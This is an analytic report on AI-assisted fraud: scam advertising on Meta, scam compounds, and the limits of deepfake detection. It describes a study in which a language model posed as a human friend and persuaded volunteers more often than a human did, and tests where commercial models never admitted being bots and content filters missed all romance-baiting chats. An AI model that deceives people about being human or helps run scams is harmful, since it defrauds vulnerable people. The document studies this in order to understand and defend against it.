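Scammers can find victims on social media without knowing anything about them. Most advertisers on Facebook or Instagram need only an account, which they can open with a name, a date of birth and either an email address or a phone number. They bid against each other in an automated auction, and Meta's software tries to show each advertisement to people whose past behaviour suggests an interest in it.

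Horwitz's test shows how little this costs. In his advertisements, he asked whether people wanted a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. He budgeted about $300 and used agencies that charged $30 or less to set up an account. More than 20,000 people saw the advertisements, and over three dozen sent inquiries. Roughly one person in 500 replied, at a cost of around $10 per inquiry if he spent the whole budget.

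The pictures showed cash raining down on a man at his computer, with no celebrity or deepfake. One reply came from a man in North Carolina who had been "up all night looking for work". Evidently, people will respond to a wildly implausible offer even without a convincing face, which fits the view that their circumstances matter more than realism. But Horwitz told everyone who replied that he was a reporter, so nobody knows how many would have paid. He also didn't run a deepfake version, which might have drawn many more replies.

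People who click on one scam advertisement are likely to see more because Meta's software treats a click as a sign of interest, according to internal company documents that Reuters reviewed in 2025. Katie Paul, who directs the Tech Transparency Project, told AARP that pausing too long over a deepfake advertisement has the same effect. Neither source covers how many more advertisements these people see, or whether seeing more is linked to greater losses.

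If the effect is large, Meta's software is doing some of the scammers' screening for them. Scammers would not have to work out who is lonely or short of money, because susceptible people would identify themselves by clicking. But some people click on an advertisement out of curiosity or to see how the trick works, and the software receives the same signal from them as from people who want to invest.

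### What Meta knew about scam advertising

The documents, which Reuters began reporting on in November 2025, also show that Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The company estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning those with clear signs of fraud, and that these earned it about $7 billion a year. On those figures, scammers paid roughly $1.30 per thousand advertisements shown.

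Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, and said the true figure was lower but declined to provide it. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. Reports may have fallen because there were fewer scams or because users had given up reporting them. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

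None of these totals counts deepfakes separately. The closest is an estimate that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements with a higher legal risk, such as those falsely claiming to represent a public figure or a well-known brand. This group would also include advertisements that use a stolen photograph of a celebrity instead of a deepfake.

Meta banned an advertiser only when its software put the probability of fraud at 95% or more. A high threshold protects honest businesses from mistaken bans but lets many probable scammers keep advertising. Meta charged suspected scammers below the threshold more to win ad auctions. Stone said this was meant to make them less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. According to the documents, the team vetting advertisers could sacrifice no more than 0.15% of Meta's total revenue, or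 about $135 million, in the first half of 2025. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

In April 2025, Meta's staff found $250,000 worth of cryptocurrency scam advertisements from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister. According to an internal document, Meta's existing policies would not have flagged the account. Meta said it removed the advertisements for other reasons.

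In the second half of 2024, a Meta team working on Chinese advertisers cut the share of the company's China revenue that came from scams and other banned advertisements from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had not ordered it to disband.

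Outside researchers can search Meta's public library of advertisements, but the results may make scams look rarer than they are. Reuters found that in Japan, Meta staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people were using to look for scams, ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found. Stone replied that these deletions removed the advertisements from Meta's platforms as well as from the library. That benefits users, but cleaning up the most popular searches first would still skew what researchers see.

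British regulators have found the same advertisers returning. The Financial Conduct Authority counted more than 1,050 unauthorised financial advertisements on Meta's platforms in one November week, and 56% came from advertisers it had already reported to the company, according to FastBull's *Over 1,000 Illegal Investment Ads Slip Through Meta's Filters*. In April 2026 the authority led 17 regulators in another week of checks. *The 66% Problem* (Damian, 2026) reports that they found 1,267 illegal advertisements, about two thirds of them from known offenders, and that those on Meta's platforms alone reached 2.3 million UK accounts. An advertisement can be illegal because the firm behind it lacks a licence, so these are not all scams, let alone deepfakes.

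In December 2025 the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, alleging that it knowingly exposed users to fraud and profited from it. Meta denies the allegations. The European Commission has formally asked Meta how it handles scam advertisements.

A group of investors filed a proposed class action in California in November 2025, alleging that Meta's advertising tools and targeting technology enabled a pump-and-dump scheme that cost victims more than $110 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Hit With Class Action Over Ads Promoting Investment Scam* (2025). If the case reaches discovery, the investors could request records of who saw the ads and how often, which would help show whether the software kept targeting people who had already responded.

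## What is new compared with advance-fee and pig-butchering fraud?

Advance-fee fraud, in which scammers ask for a small payment in return for a large sum that never comes, is more than 200 years old. Pig-butchering fraud, or romance baiting, is about ten years old. Both made money before scammers had fake video, so comparing them with AI video scams gives some idea of what the video adds.

### From the Spanish Prisoner to the Nigerian prince

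In the late eighteenth century, businessmen began to receive letters about a prisoner in Spain. The writer claimed to be smuggling out someone connected to a wealthy family, and promised a share of the family's money to anyone who helped him bribe the guards. A letter from about 1830 instead offers a casket holding 16,000 francs in gold and the diamonds of a late marchioness.

The modern international version of advance-fee fraud became popular in the 1980s. In one letter, a self-described director of Nigeria's state oil company asked for help moving $20 million of unspent budget abroad. The recipient would keep 30%, and at first had to send only company letterhead and bank account numbers. In other versions the sender was a prince, so the fraud became known as the "Nigerian prince" scam. It is also called 419 fraud, after a section of the Nigerian criminal code, although many senders have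 never lived in Nigeria.

Once the target agrees to help, the scammer invents a reason to ask for money, such as a bribe for a banker or a minimum balance the target must hold before the transfer. The victim pays, and the scammer either invents another fee or disappears. Forged documents with stamps and seals make the story look official, and the "lawyer" and the "banker" are often the same person writing under two names. Each payment makes it harder to stop, because stopping means accepting that the earlier payments are lost. In many versions, the scammer also hints that the fortune is stolen, so victims can't ask a friend or the police for advice without admitting that they meant to take part in a crime.

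Email removed the cost of postage. One scammer estimated that he sent 500 emails a day and got about seven replies. That is one person's guess, but it shows that contacting 500 people takes almost no effort and most of the work is in dealing with the seven who reply. An implausible story may even help the scammer by putting off people who would never pay.

The advance-fee story is hardly more believable than it was in 1830, and people still pay. The FBI received 7,762 complaints of advance-fee fraud in 2025, with losses of $156 million. Among people aged 60 and over, these complaints have stayed close to 2,000 a year since 2023, while their complaints of investment fraud rose from 6,443 to 16,926. A fraud evidently doesn't have to be realistic to make money. A more realistic approach might still make more from the same people, and the growth of investment fraud suggests that scammers have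 found something that works better than advance-fee letters.

### From Chinese dating sites to scam compounds

Pig-butchering fraud began in China in 2016 or earlier, at first on same-sex dating sites. The Chinese name, *shā zhū pán*, compares winning a victim's trust to fattening a pig before slaughter. Since 2024, Interpol has recommended the term "romance baiting" instead, partly because the older name may discourage victims from coming forward.

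The fraud spread through Southeast Asia during the COVID-19 pandemic. In Sihanoukville, a Cambodian casino town, gambling gangs had lost their customers to the pandemic and a government crackdown on gambling, and many turned their casinos into offices for online fraud. Others set up in parts of Myanmar outside the central government's control, especially around Myawaddy on the Thai border. The UN Human Rights Office estimates that traffickers have trapped hundreds of thousands of people in scam centres in the two countries.

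The main difference between pig-butchering and the older advance-fee fraud is that the victim sees the money. Instead of just reading about a prince's fortune in letters, a pig-butchering victim watches a balance grow on a trading platform and can often withdraw a little of it. According to the FBI, scammers also offer victims loans so that they can invest more.

The fee that scammers demand before a withdrawal is itself an advance-fee fraud. As in the Nigerian prince scam, the victim pays a relatively small sum to release a large one that doesn't exist. But here the victim has watched the supposed fortune grow for weeks, and some of it is their own savings.

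Financial experience doesn't always protect people. Shan Hanes, chief executive of a small Kansas bank, embezzled $47 million from the bank and put it into a cryptocurrency scheme that may have been a pig-butchering scam. The bank failed in 2023, and a court later sentenced him to 24 years in prison.

### The three frauds compared

Scammers can use fake videos in either advance-fee or pig-butchering fraud, so AI video scams are not quite a third kind of fraud. The last column of the table describes their most common forms. The FBI has no category for pig-butchering fraud, so the table uses its figure for cryptocurrency investment fraud, which includes most of it.

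| | Advance-fee fraud | Pig-butchering fraud | AI video scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | A letter or mass email from a stranger | A "wrong number" text, dating profile or social media message | A deepfake advertisement, or a call in a borrowed face or voice |
| Source of trust | Official-looking documents | A relationship, then apparent profits | A familiar face or voice, or a call that "proves" a stranger is real |
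| Duration | Open-ended, with a new fee after each payment | Weeks or months | Minutes for an emergency call, weeks or longer for an investment |
| Labour | One person or a small group playing several characters | Large teams working in shifts, many of them under coercion | Little for an advertisement, but "brokers" or chat workers must follow it up |
| Average loss per complaint, 2025 | $20,100 | $117,400 | $145,100 for AI-linked investment fraud, $40,000 for all AI-linked complaints |
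| Payment route | Usually a wire transfer | Mostly cryptocurrency | Cryptocurrency features in 74% of AI-linked losses |

The averages come from dividing the FBI's losses by its complaints. A few enormous losses pull them up, so most victims probably lost less.

From left to right, the largest increase in average loss is between advance-fee fraud and investment fraud of all kinds, which averages $118,500. Most of that increase has no obvious connection to AI, so the rising averages don't necessarily mean that AI makes victims lose more. Investment scammers look for people with savings and give them reasons to keep adding to an account, while advance-fee scammers deliberately keep their fees small.

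The smaller difference, $118,500 versus $145,100 for AI-linked investment complaints, is no better evidence that AI raises losses. The label depends on what victims noticed and mentioned, so the two figures do not separate fraud that used AI from fraud that did not.

Age could also distort the comparison. Investment victims aged 60 or over lost $207,900 on average, against $91,500 for everyone else. If older people made up a larger share of those who mentioned AI, that group's average loss would be higher even if AI had no effect on losses. A fair test would compare victims of similar age and wealth who faced the same kind of scam, with and without an AI-generated fake.

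The average loss in the 105 advance-fee complaints that mention AI is $15,600, less than the $20,100 for advance-fee fraud as a whole. The FBI counts lottery and inheritance scams separately, although many of them work the same way. For those scams, the average loss is higher in complaints that mention AI, at $83,100 compared with $34,500 overall. But the $83,100 average comes from only 54 complaints, so two or three large losses could account for the gap.

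### Inside the compounds

Gressel and colleagues give the fullest account of how the compounds work and how they use AI. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 115 low-level scammers and 30 people in more senior or specialised roles, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. They also interviewed five victims from a Chinese support group. They found most interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts. They had good reason to choose people who were safe and willing to talk, but those people may not be typical of everyone in the compounds.

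Researchers identified more than 500 suspected scam sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. A compound may house several "companies", each with divisions that run particular scams. The researchers worked out who did what in one division in Myanmar, which had about 300 staff, using floor plans drawn by survivors and staffing figures confirmed by personnel workers.

In that division, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages of the scam, the Hook and the Line. In the Hook, they sent mass messages and dropped unpromising contacts. In the Line, they chatted with the remaining targets every day to build trust. The other 13% handled the Sinker, in which the victim invests, along with management, money laundering and technical work. These figures describe a single division, and others may divide the work differently.

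The low-level work requires little skill. New arrivals get scripts to copy and paste and training in how to give a target "emotional value". Managers threaten or beat workers who miss their quotas, and charge them inflated prices that keep them in debt. One worker received a bill for breathing the sea air. Wu (2025), in *Inside the compounds of Asia's $10 billion scam industry*, describes trafficked staff who sleep where they work and spend 16 hours a day texting "hello" over and over.

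All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed after mid-2024 reported using AI in their daily work. They mostly used chatbots to translate messages, polish their style and draft replies based on the conversation so far. Fewer than 35% described more ambitious experiments, such as one worker using AI to hold several conversations at once.

Synthetic media falls in the top band of the study, meaning at least 75% of the 34 reported it. Their examples include brief "verification" calls in which a worker wears someone else's face. Synthetic media also includes fake pictures that keep a character looking the same on different sites, so the 75% is not the share of victims, or even of operations, that had such a call. A compound can also use a tool routinely while any one victim sees it only once or twice, if at all.

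Nobody told the researchers about a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a language model. The researchers expect falling prices to change that, at least for the Hook and the Line. They think people will keep control of the Sinker, where a mistake could waste weeks of work.

More recent evidence shows that AI lets each worker handle many more targets. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) reports on Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella and had four days to make each target fall in love. With AI software, he chatted to more than 100 people at a time while supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people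 in at least 17 countries in one month. That is about 1,700 a day, so few of the conversations can have got much beyond a greeting.

C4ADS (2026), a security nonprofit that worked on the same investigation, examined the software. One product translates messages in more than 100 languages. Another gathers conversations from 15 platforms in one place, generates automatic replies and keeps a record of each target so that one scammer can hand the target to another. Scammers who bought these tools took in tens of millions of dollars in total, according to Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*, but this figure doesn't show how much the software added.

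### Workers who appear on camera

Compounds also recruit people just for video calls. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring "AI models" to seal the deal* (2026) describes advertisements for "AI models", people hired to handle around a hundred live calls a day. Over a twelve-hour shift with no breaks, that leaves about seven minutes per call. That is enough time to show a doubtful target that a woman exists and knows his name, but not to build a relationship, so the chat workers have to do that before and after the call.

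The pay in recruitment advertisements suggests that a live face is valuable to scammers. Le (2026), in *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread*, found an October 2026 advertisement on Telegram that offered $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a job in Pakistan, working from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. The same recruiter also wanted a "real model" in Vietnam for "European love stories". Moses Ngeth, a Cambodian analyst who has studied thousands of such advertisements, says they typically recruit attractive women for video calls in romance scams.

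These job advertisements are some of the better evidence that victims' vulnerability doesn't by itself determine whether a scam succeeds. If lonely people would pay regardless of what they saw, a syndicate that uses captives to type its messages would have no reason to offer thousands of dollars for someone to appear on video. The advertised wage may be false, since traffickers recruit people with attractive offers. The request for a *real* model also suggests that software alone still can't do the job, or that recruiters don't trust it to.

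### A week with two strangers

The syndicates' choices show what they think works. The seven-day experiment by Gressel and colleagues tried to measure what works in text conversations by comparing a human partner with a language model posing as human.

The researchers recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and related networks. Four took part only in a pilot, and ten of the other 32 withdrew, which left 22 people from 12 countries. They messaged both partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers banned voice notes, calls and video. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on real scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic.

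Instant replies in perfect paragraphs would have revealed that a language model was writing, so the researchers made its replies slower, shorter and less tidy, and gave it a memory of earlier days. It sometimes made glaring mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name, and recovered by apologizing for being forgetful. Several participants suspected at some point that they were talking to a machine, but nearly all of them convinced themselves otherwise. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one, a result the researchers attributed to hindsight.

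On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app in place of the fake trading app used in a real scam. Volunteers complied with 46% of the program's requests and 18% of the human's. They also sent most of their messages to the program, which one called "a very good listener", and gave it higher scores for overall trust (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 1% of the time).

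With 22 people, those percentages mean about ten installations at the program's request and four at the human's. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the same people obeyed both. If all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the program, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If one of the four refused the program, that figure rises to 7%.

The two partners also recommended different apps, with different pretexts. The human suggested a puzzle game, and the program suggested a productivity tool. Some volunteers may have found a productivity tool more useful, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the better conversation. The trust scores are a more reliable result because they depend less directly on the choice of app.

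The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, not real scammers, and they did the chatting as part of their normal work. A practised or frightened scammer might have done better. The volunteers had agreed to keep talking, whereas a real target can stop replying after the first message. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. The experiment makes it plausible that a program can do the work of the 87%, at least for a week and with people who have agreed to keep replying.

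The researchers also tested whether existing safeguards would catch such a program. They asked three commercial models, each playing a human character, whether they were bots, and none disclosed it in any trial. Three content filters then checked 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations and correctly flagged none of them. One filter caught 98% of conversations from tax scams, which contain threats and demands for money. The friendly chat in romance baiting contains neither, and a human has probably taken over by the time anyone mentions a large investment.

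### The compounds in late 2026

Gressel and colleagues predicted that police raids would push syndicates towards automation, because software doesn't need housing as workers do. Cambodia's long crackdown, which began in July 2025, has since provided a partial test. CNA's *Cambodia says it shut down over 700 cyberscam compounds* (2026) reports that, by the end of August 2026, the government said it had shut more than 700 compounds and was holding over 3,400 suspects for trial. The government also announced that no compounds remained.

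By the end of October, Cambodia had raided 972 locations and sent home 23,760 foreigners, with 5,032 suspects in pre-trial detention, according to official figures in Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026). The authorities had earlier declared that there were no sites left, so either they kept finding more or a "location" is smaller than a compound.

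By contrast, Amnesty International had identified 86 scam compounds in Cambodia by April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Cambodia's 'performative' crackdowns fail to stop scam centres* (2026). The increase may partly reflect better research. But the government had intervened at only 24 of the 86, according to AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026). Amnesty's figures predate the last months of raids, so many more sites may have closed since.

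The raids have mostly caught workers. Cambodia arrested Chen Zhi, founder of the Prince Group conglomerate, in January 2026 and extradited him to China. The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026) reports hardly any other arrests of the powerful people whom the United States links to the compounds. Thousands of former workers are stranded without papers or money, and Le reports that bosses are trying to rehire them because they already know how to run a long scam.

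In late 2025, Myanmar's military raided and bombed KK Park, the country's most notorious compound. It was one of around 30 along the Thai border (Kinetz, 2025). In July 2026, the military said it had demolished 69 buildings at Shwe Kokko, another centre. Burma News International's *Scam Operations Persist in Myanmar's Myawaddy Despite Junta's Staged Crackdowns* reports that residents dismissed this as theatre. In September, syndicates south of Myawaddy were moving deeper into an armed group's territory, but to escape fighting rather than the police.

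The bosses who left Cambodia have so far set up smaller offices in hotels and apartments in other countries, including Vietnam, Timor-Leste and Nigeria, instead of replacing their staff with software. In October 2026, Vietnamese police charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese person over romance scams run from a rented hotel, with equipment and data brought from Cambodia. The group avoided hiring or targeting Vietnamese people so as to attract less attention. Police put its takings at nearly $2 million.

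Ngo Minh Hieu, a Vietnamese investigator, told Le that a 15-person operation now costs less than $4,000 to start, because scammers can buy scripts, personal data and money laundering as services. That is less than the advertised monthly pay for the video model in Pakistan. More of the recruits now seem to be volunteers. Some post CVs that list their languages, the countries they have targeted and the size of the teams they have managed. Forced labour remains part of the industry, but the person typing is not necessarily a captive.

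### What AI video replaces, speeds up and leaves alone

AI video mainly replaces the stolen photograph. FRONTLINE's *Scammers Stole His Image To Lure the Lovesick* (2026) recounts how romance scammers used one man's pictures in hundreds of fake profiles for more than eight years, and how some victims came looking for him. When the face is invented, there is no real person for victims to find. In investment advertisements, deepfakes serve the same purpose as celebrity photographs and, before those, the forged stamps on letters from supposed princes.

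AI-generated video speeds up the stage at which a target decides whether the other person is real. A scammer who once had to make excuses whenever a target asked for a video call can now convince them in minutes. Advertisements also save time because scammers don't have to send a thousand greetings to find the few people who are interested. Most of the other gains in speed come from text. Translation and automatic replies allowed Koorimannil to approach 50,000 people in a month.

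The way these scams collect money has changed much less. Scammers don't need AI to show false balances or invent fees, and one survivor told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of a trading site, including its source code, cost a little over $200. Scammers still have to launder what they take, and they still leave the final persuasion to their most skilled people.

Victims therefore send the largest sums at the stage where fake video plays the smallest part, so realism alone is unlikely to explain the losses. But fake video can still contribute by keeping victims involved until then. If a seven-minute fake video call keeps a cautious person from leaving in the second week, it has contributed to a loss in the eighth week, even though the victim saw no fake video when they paid.

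The syndicates may already hold the data to measure how persuasive video calls are, since their software tracks each target from one scammer to the next. Investigators who seize those records could compare how many targets paid with and without a video call. They would have to allow for how scammers choose whom to call. Video will look more persuasive than it is if scammers mainly call targets who were about to pay anyway, and less persuasive than it is if they mainly call suspicious ones.

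## Can people or software tell that a video is fake?

In experiments, people correctly distinguish real videos from AI-generated ones between 50% and nearly 90% of the time, depending on the clips and viewing conditions. Software is often more accurate than people on familiar kinds of fakes, but its accuracy is much lower on new kinds.

### What a detection score measures

In a typical experiment, participants watch a series of clips, about half of them fake, and label each one real or fake. Accuracy is the share of labels they get right. Someone who guesses will score about 50%, and so will someone who answers "real" every time.

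Researchers need two other rates to separate a viewer's ability to spot fakes from a habit of calling videos fake. The hit rate is the share of fakes that the viewer calls fake, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine clips that the viewer calls fake. A viewer who simply becomes more suspicious will raise both. Only someone who can tell the difference has a much higher hit rate than false positive rate, so the gap between the two is a rough measure of that ability. The gap is zero for a person who calls everything fake, even though that person catches every fake.

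Detection software, like human viewers, catches some fakes and wrongly flags some genuine videos. It gives each video a score, and its operator sets the threshold above which a video is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine videos.

### How well people do

For *As Good as a Coin Toss* (2025), researchers asked 1,276 people to classify images, sound and video as real or fake in online surveys designed to feel like browsing a news feed. Overall accuracy was 51.2%, with 50.7% for silent video and 54.5% for video with sound. Participants tended to answer "real" and could barely tell the difference, calling 38.8% of the items containing synthetic media fake, but also 35.4% of the genuine ones.

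*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026) reported much better results from 195 people aged 21 to 40. Each watched four short clips of public figures speaking, two of them deepfakes from YouTube and other public sources. They caught 72% of the deepfakes and wrongly flagged 21% of the genuine clips. Pasternak and colleagues tested 80 people in person, with 30 clips each, and the 31 with no hearing loss were right 88% of the time.

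In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 36 silent clips of historical scenes, film-like scenes and nature. Some were real, and others came from newer generators, including Google's text-to-video model Veo 3. Participants caught 79% of the clips made by animating a still picture, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had generated from text. They also flagged 36% of the real clips as fake, so they could barely distinguish Veo 3's output from real footage. However, only six clips came from Veo 3, and the designers had picked the best of several attempts.

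The table sets the four studies side by side. Some of its rates are worked out from the accuracies the researchers published.

| Study | Participants | Material | Fakes caught | Genuine items flagged | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *As Good as a Coin Toss* | 1,276 | Images, sound and video in a simulated feed | 38.8% | 35.4% | 3 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | Silent scenes, some from Veo 3 | 57% | 36% | 21 |
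| Chen and Goh | 195, aged 21–40 | Public figures speaking | 72% | 21% | 51 |
| Pasternak and colleagues | 31 with no hearing loss | Recorded talking heads | about 87% | 11% | about 76 |

On average, participants in a study by Sarfraz and colleagues said that slightly under half of the clips were AI-generated. This doesn't really support the paper's claim of a general bias towards that answer, but the bias does appear in nature scenes, where participants mistook about half of the genuine footage for AI.

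It is hard to say how much of the spread in the table comes from the fakes and how much from the setting. Chen and Goh's participants were young and watched clips of famous people. They may have known how these people usually behave, and some may have seen the clips before. These clips are more like a celebrity advertisement than a dating-site video of an invented stranger. *As Good as a Coin Toss* suggests that its feed-like conditions may have made detection harder than in earlier studies.

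Averages over many studies hide this variety. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier research), covers 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5% overall and 57.3% for video. The margin of error for the overall figure runs from 48.9% to 62.1%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing, so the researchers conclude that people perform at chance level. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still faces, found an average of 56.1%, and concluded that people do better than chance. The disagreement hardly matters to someone deciding whether to trust a video, because either average means being wrong more than four times in ten.

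The first meta-analysis also reports that people have a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake, which it calls "worse than chance". A hit rate below 50% is what to expect from people who usually answer "real", so it doesn't mean that viewers would do better by reversing their answers. Reversing them would make viewers call most genuine videos fake.

The search for those 56 papers ended in October 2024, before Veo 3 existed. People will probably be worse at detecting videos from newer generators. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on synthetic legal evidence, cites a study in which detection rates for AI images fell substantially as generators improved.

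In one of the few tests from 2026, the British consumer group Which? showed 514 adults a selection of real and deepfake videos, and seven in ten failed to sort them all correctly (Fox, 2026, *Realistic deepfakes leave people at the 'mercy of scammers'*). The results are less gloomy than that headline suggests. About three in ten participants sorted every video correctly, whereas someone guessing on just three videos would do so only one time in eight, so the group did better than guessing.

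### Age, hearing and the clues people use

In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, older participants were less accurate with every kind of media, and accuracy fell most steeply with age when the media included sound. But age explained only about 4% of the variation in scores, so many older participants must have outscored many younger ones, and age is a poor predictor of how well someone can spot a fake.

The researchers speculate that failing eyesight and hearing may be responsible. Pasternak and colleagues give some reason to doubt that partial hearing loss matters much. When only the sound was fake, their 15 hard-of-hearing participants caught 90.0% of the clips, practically the same as people with no hearing loss (90.3%), though this was a small group. Deaf participants without cochlear implants caught 41.2%, but they also called about the same proportion of genuine clips fake, so they were doing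 no better than guessing.

The deaf and hard-of-hearing participants scored 76.4%, compared with 88.0% for the other participants, mainly because they flagged more of the genuine clips as fake (29.7% compared with 11.2%). A lower score can therefore mean that someone is too suspicious rather than easy to fool.

Familiarity with deepfakes made little difference in *As Good as a Coin Toss*. People who called themselves highly familiar with synthetic media were right 51.9% of the time, compared with 51.1% for those who had never heard of it. Sound helped a little, raising accuracy on the same 30 videos from 50.7% to 55.9%, which matters because many platforms play videos silently by default.

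Chen and Goh asked participants which clues they had used. Those who looked at the person's appearance, such as irregularities in the face, were 84% accurate on deepfakes. Those who judged by production quality got only 48% right and tended to be overconfident. Production quality doesn't show whether a video is genuine, and scammers can easily make a fake look polished. Participants were about as confident about deepfakes as about genuine clips (3.56 and 3.57 on a five-point scale), although they made more mistakes with deepfakes.

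People detect fakes more accurately when they have help. In *As good as chance*, average accuracy rose, but only to 65%, in experiments that gave people training with feedback, support from AI or fakes whose flaws had been exaggerated.

### Viewers who are not looking for a fake

In nearly all of these studies, participants knew they were supposed to look for fakes. Scam victims get no such instruction, and their attention is on an investment, a cure or a new friend.

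*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023) tested whether people notice a deepfake when they haven't been warned about one. One group watched a deepfake among four genuine videos, and a control group watched only genuine videos. When asked whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary, 32.9% of the first group said yes, compared with 34.1% of the control group. These answers give no sign that anyone noticed the deepfake.

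In the study *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, some participants were told beforehand that at least one of the five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked out the deepfake and nothing else, hardly more than the 20% expected from picking one video at random. Nearly half flagged more than one video. The paper suggests that the warning made people more sceptical of everything they saw.

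The deepfake in that study had neutral content, whereas a scam advertisement promises extraordinary profits, which can make people suspicious even if the face is perfect. Most people who see a scam advertisement do nothing. When Reuters advertised a fake investment offer as a test, without a deepfake, only about one in 500 people replied. If few viewers notice that a video is fake and few pay, most of those who don't pay must have other reasons. Many have no money to invest, no interest in investing or a general distrust of advertisements.

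This gives the vulnerability claim some support, but realism may still matter, because the people who replied might have kept scrolling if the face had looked obviously fake.

### How detection software works, and where it fails

Most detectors are programs that learn to tell genuine images or videos from fake ones by training on labeled examples of both. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (Aczel, Vettor and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual traces of a fake: odd pixel patterns, unnatural textures, irregular noise, and small errors in geometry or lighting. Some programs first convert the picture into frequencies, which describe roughly how often the brightness changes across it, because generators can leave patterns there that people can't see in the picture itself.

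Detection software works well on familiar material. *Unmasking Illusions* (2024) compared people with five AI detectors on deepfakes with sound. The people were right 65.6% of the time, and every detector was significantly more accurate.

Detection software can miss new kinds of fakes because it learns the traces left by the fakes in its training set. Image generators built on different methods leave different traces, and Aczel and colleagues note that detectors trained on the older kind have failed on the newer. Pasternak and colleagues point out a related problem with video. Many detectors look for signs of tampering, such as a mismatch between an altered mouth and an untouched soundtrack. A clip generated entirely from scratch hasn't been tampered with, so it may have no such mismatch.

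Compression can wipe out the traces that detectors rely on, and low resolution can hide them. Aczel and colleagues tested detectors on medical images at different resolutions. Most did comparatively poorly on images 32 pixels wide, but all reached very high accuracy at 128 pixels.

On the Deepfake-Eval-2024 benchmark, detectors' scores fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images under real-world conditions, according to Erukude, Marella and Veluru (2026) in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats*. The score is the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5, so halving even a perfect score would make a detector no better than guessing. Generators and detectors have both changed since 2024, so these figures can't be used to estimate the error rates of current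 products. The underlying weaknesses remain, and Pasternak and colleagues were still listing them in September 2026.

There is also a mathematical limit. Aczel and colleagues compare the probability that a given image occurs among real pictures with the probability that a generator produces it. As long as the two differ for some images, a detector can do better than guessing. If they are identical for every image, the image contains no information about where it came from. The best any detector can then do is always give the more common answer:

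best possible accuracy = the larger of (share of real images, share of fakes)

With equal numbers of real and fake videos, that is 50%. Scams can work without a perfect generator, and the proof doesn't show how close current generators are to perfect. But it means detectors have no guaranteed long-term advantage.

If only one video in 1,000 is fake, a program that labels every video genuine is 99.9% accurate even though it detects no fakes.

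### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that one video in 1,000 on a platform is a scam fake. A detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine videos. Out of 100,000 videos, 100 are fake and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 genuine ones, or 4,995. That makes 5,085 alarms, of which 90 are right:

90 ÷ (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%

More than 98% of the alarms are false, even though the detector is right about 95% of the videos. The one-in-1,000 figure is only an illustration, but the result depends heavily on it. The next table shows the same detector's results for 100,000 videos with different proportions of fakes.

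| Share of videos that are fake | Fakes flagged | Genuine videos flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1 in 5 | 18,000 | 4,000 | 82% |
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |

Laboratory tests usually resemble the last row, and a social media feed is probably closer to the first. The third or fourth row may fit someone who checks a single video because a stranger in it has asked for money. The same program could be nearly useless for scanning a whole platform but quite helpful to that person, if it still works on a compressed clip from an unfamiliar generator.

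Catching more fakes would barely improve the result in the first row. Even if the detector caught all 100, only 2% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise that share to 47%. But a stricter threshold also lets more fakes through, just as Meta's threshold for bans let probable scammers keep advertising.

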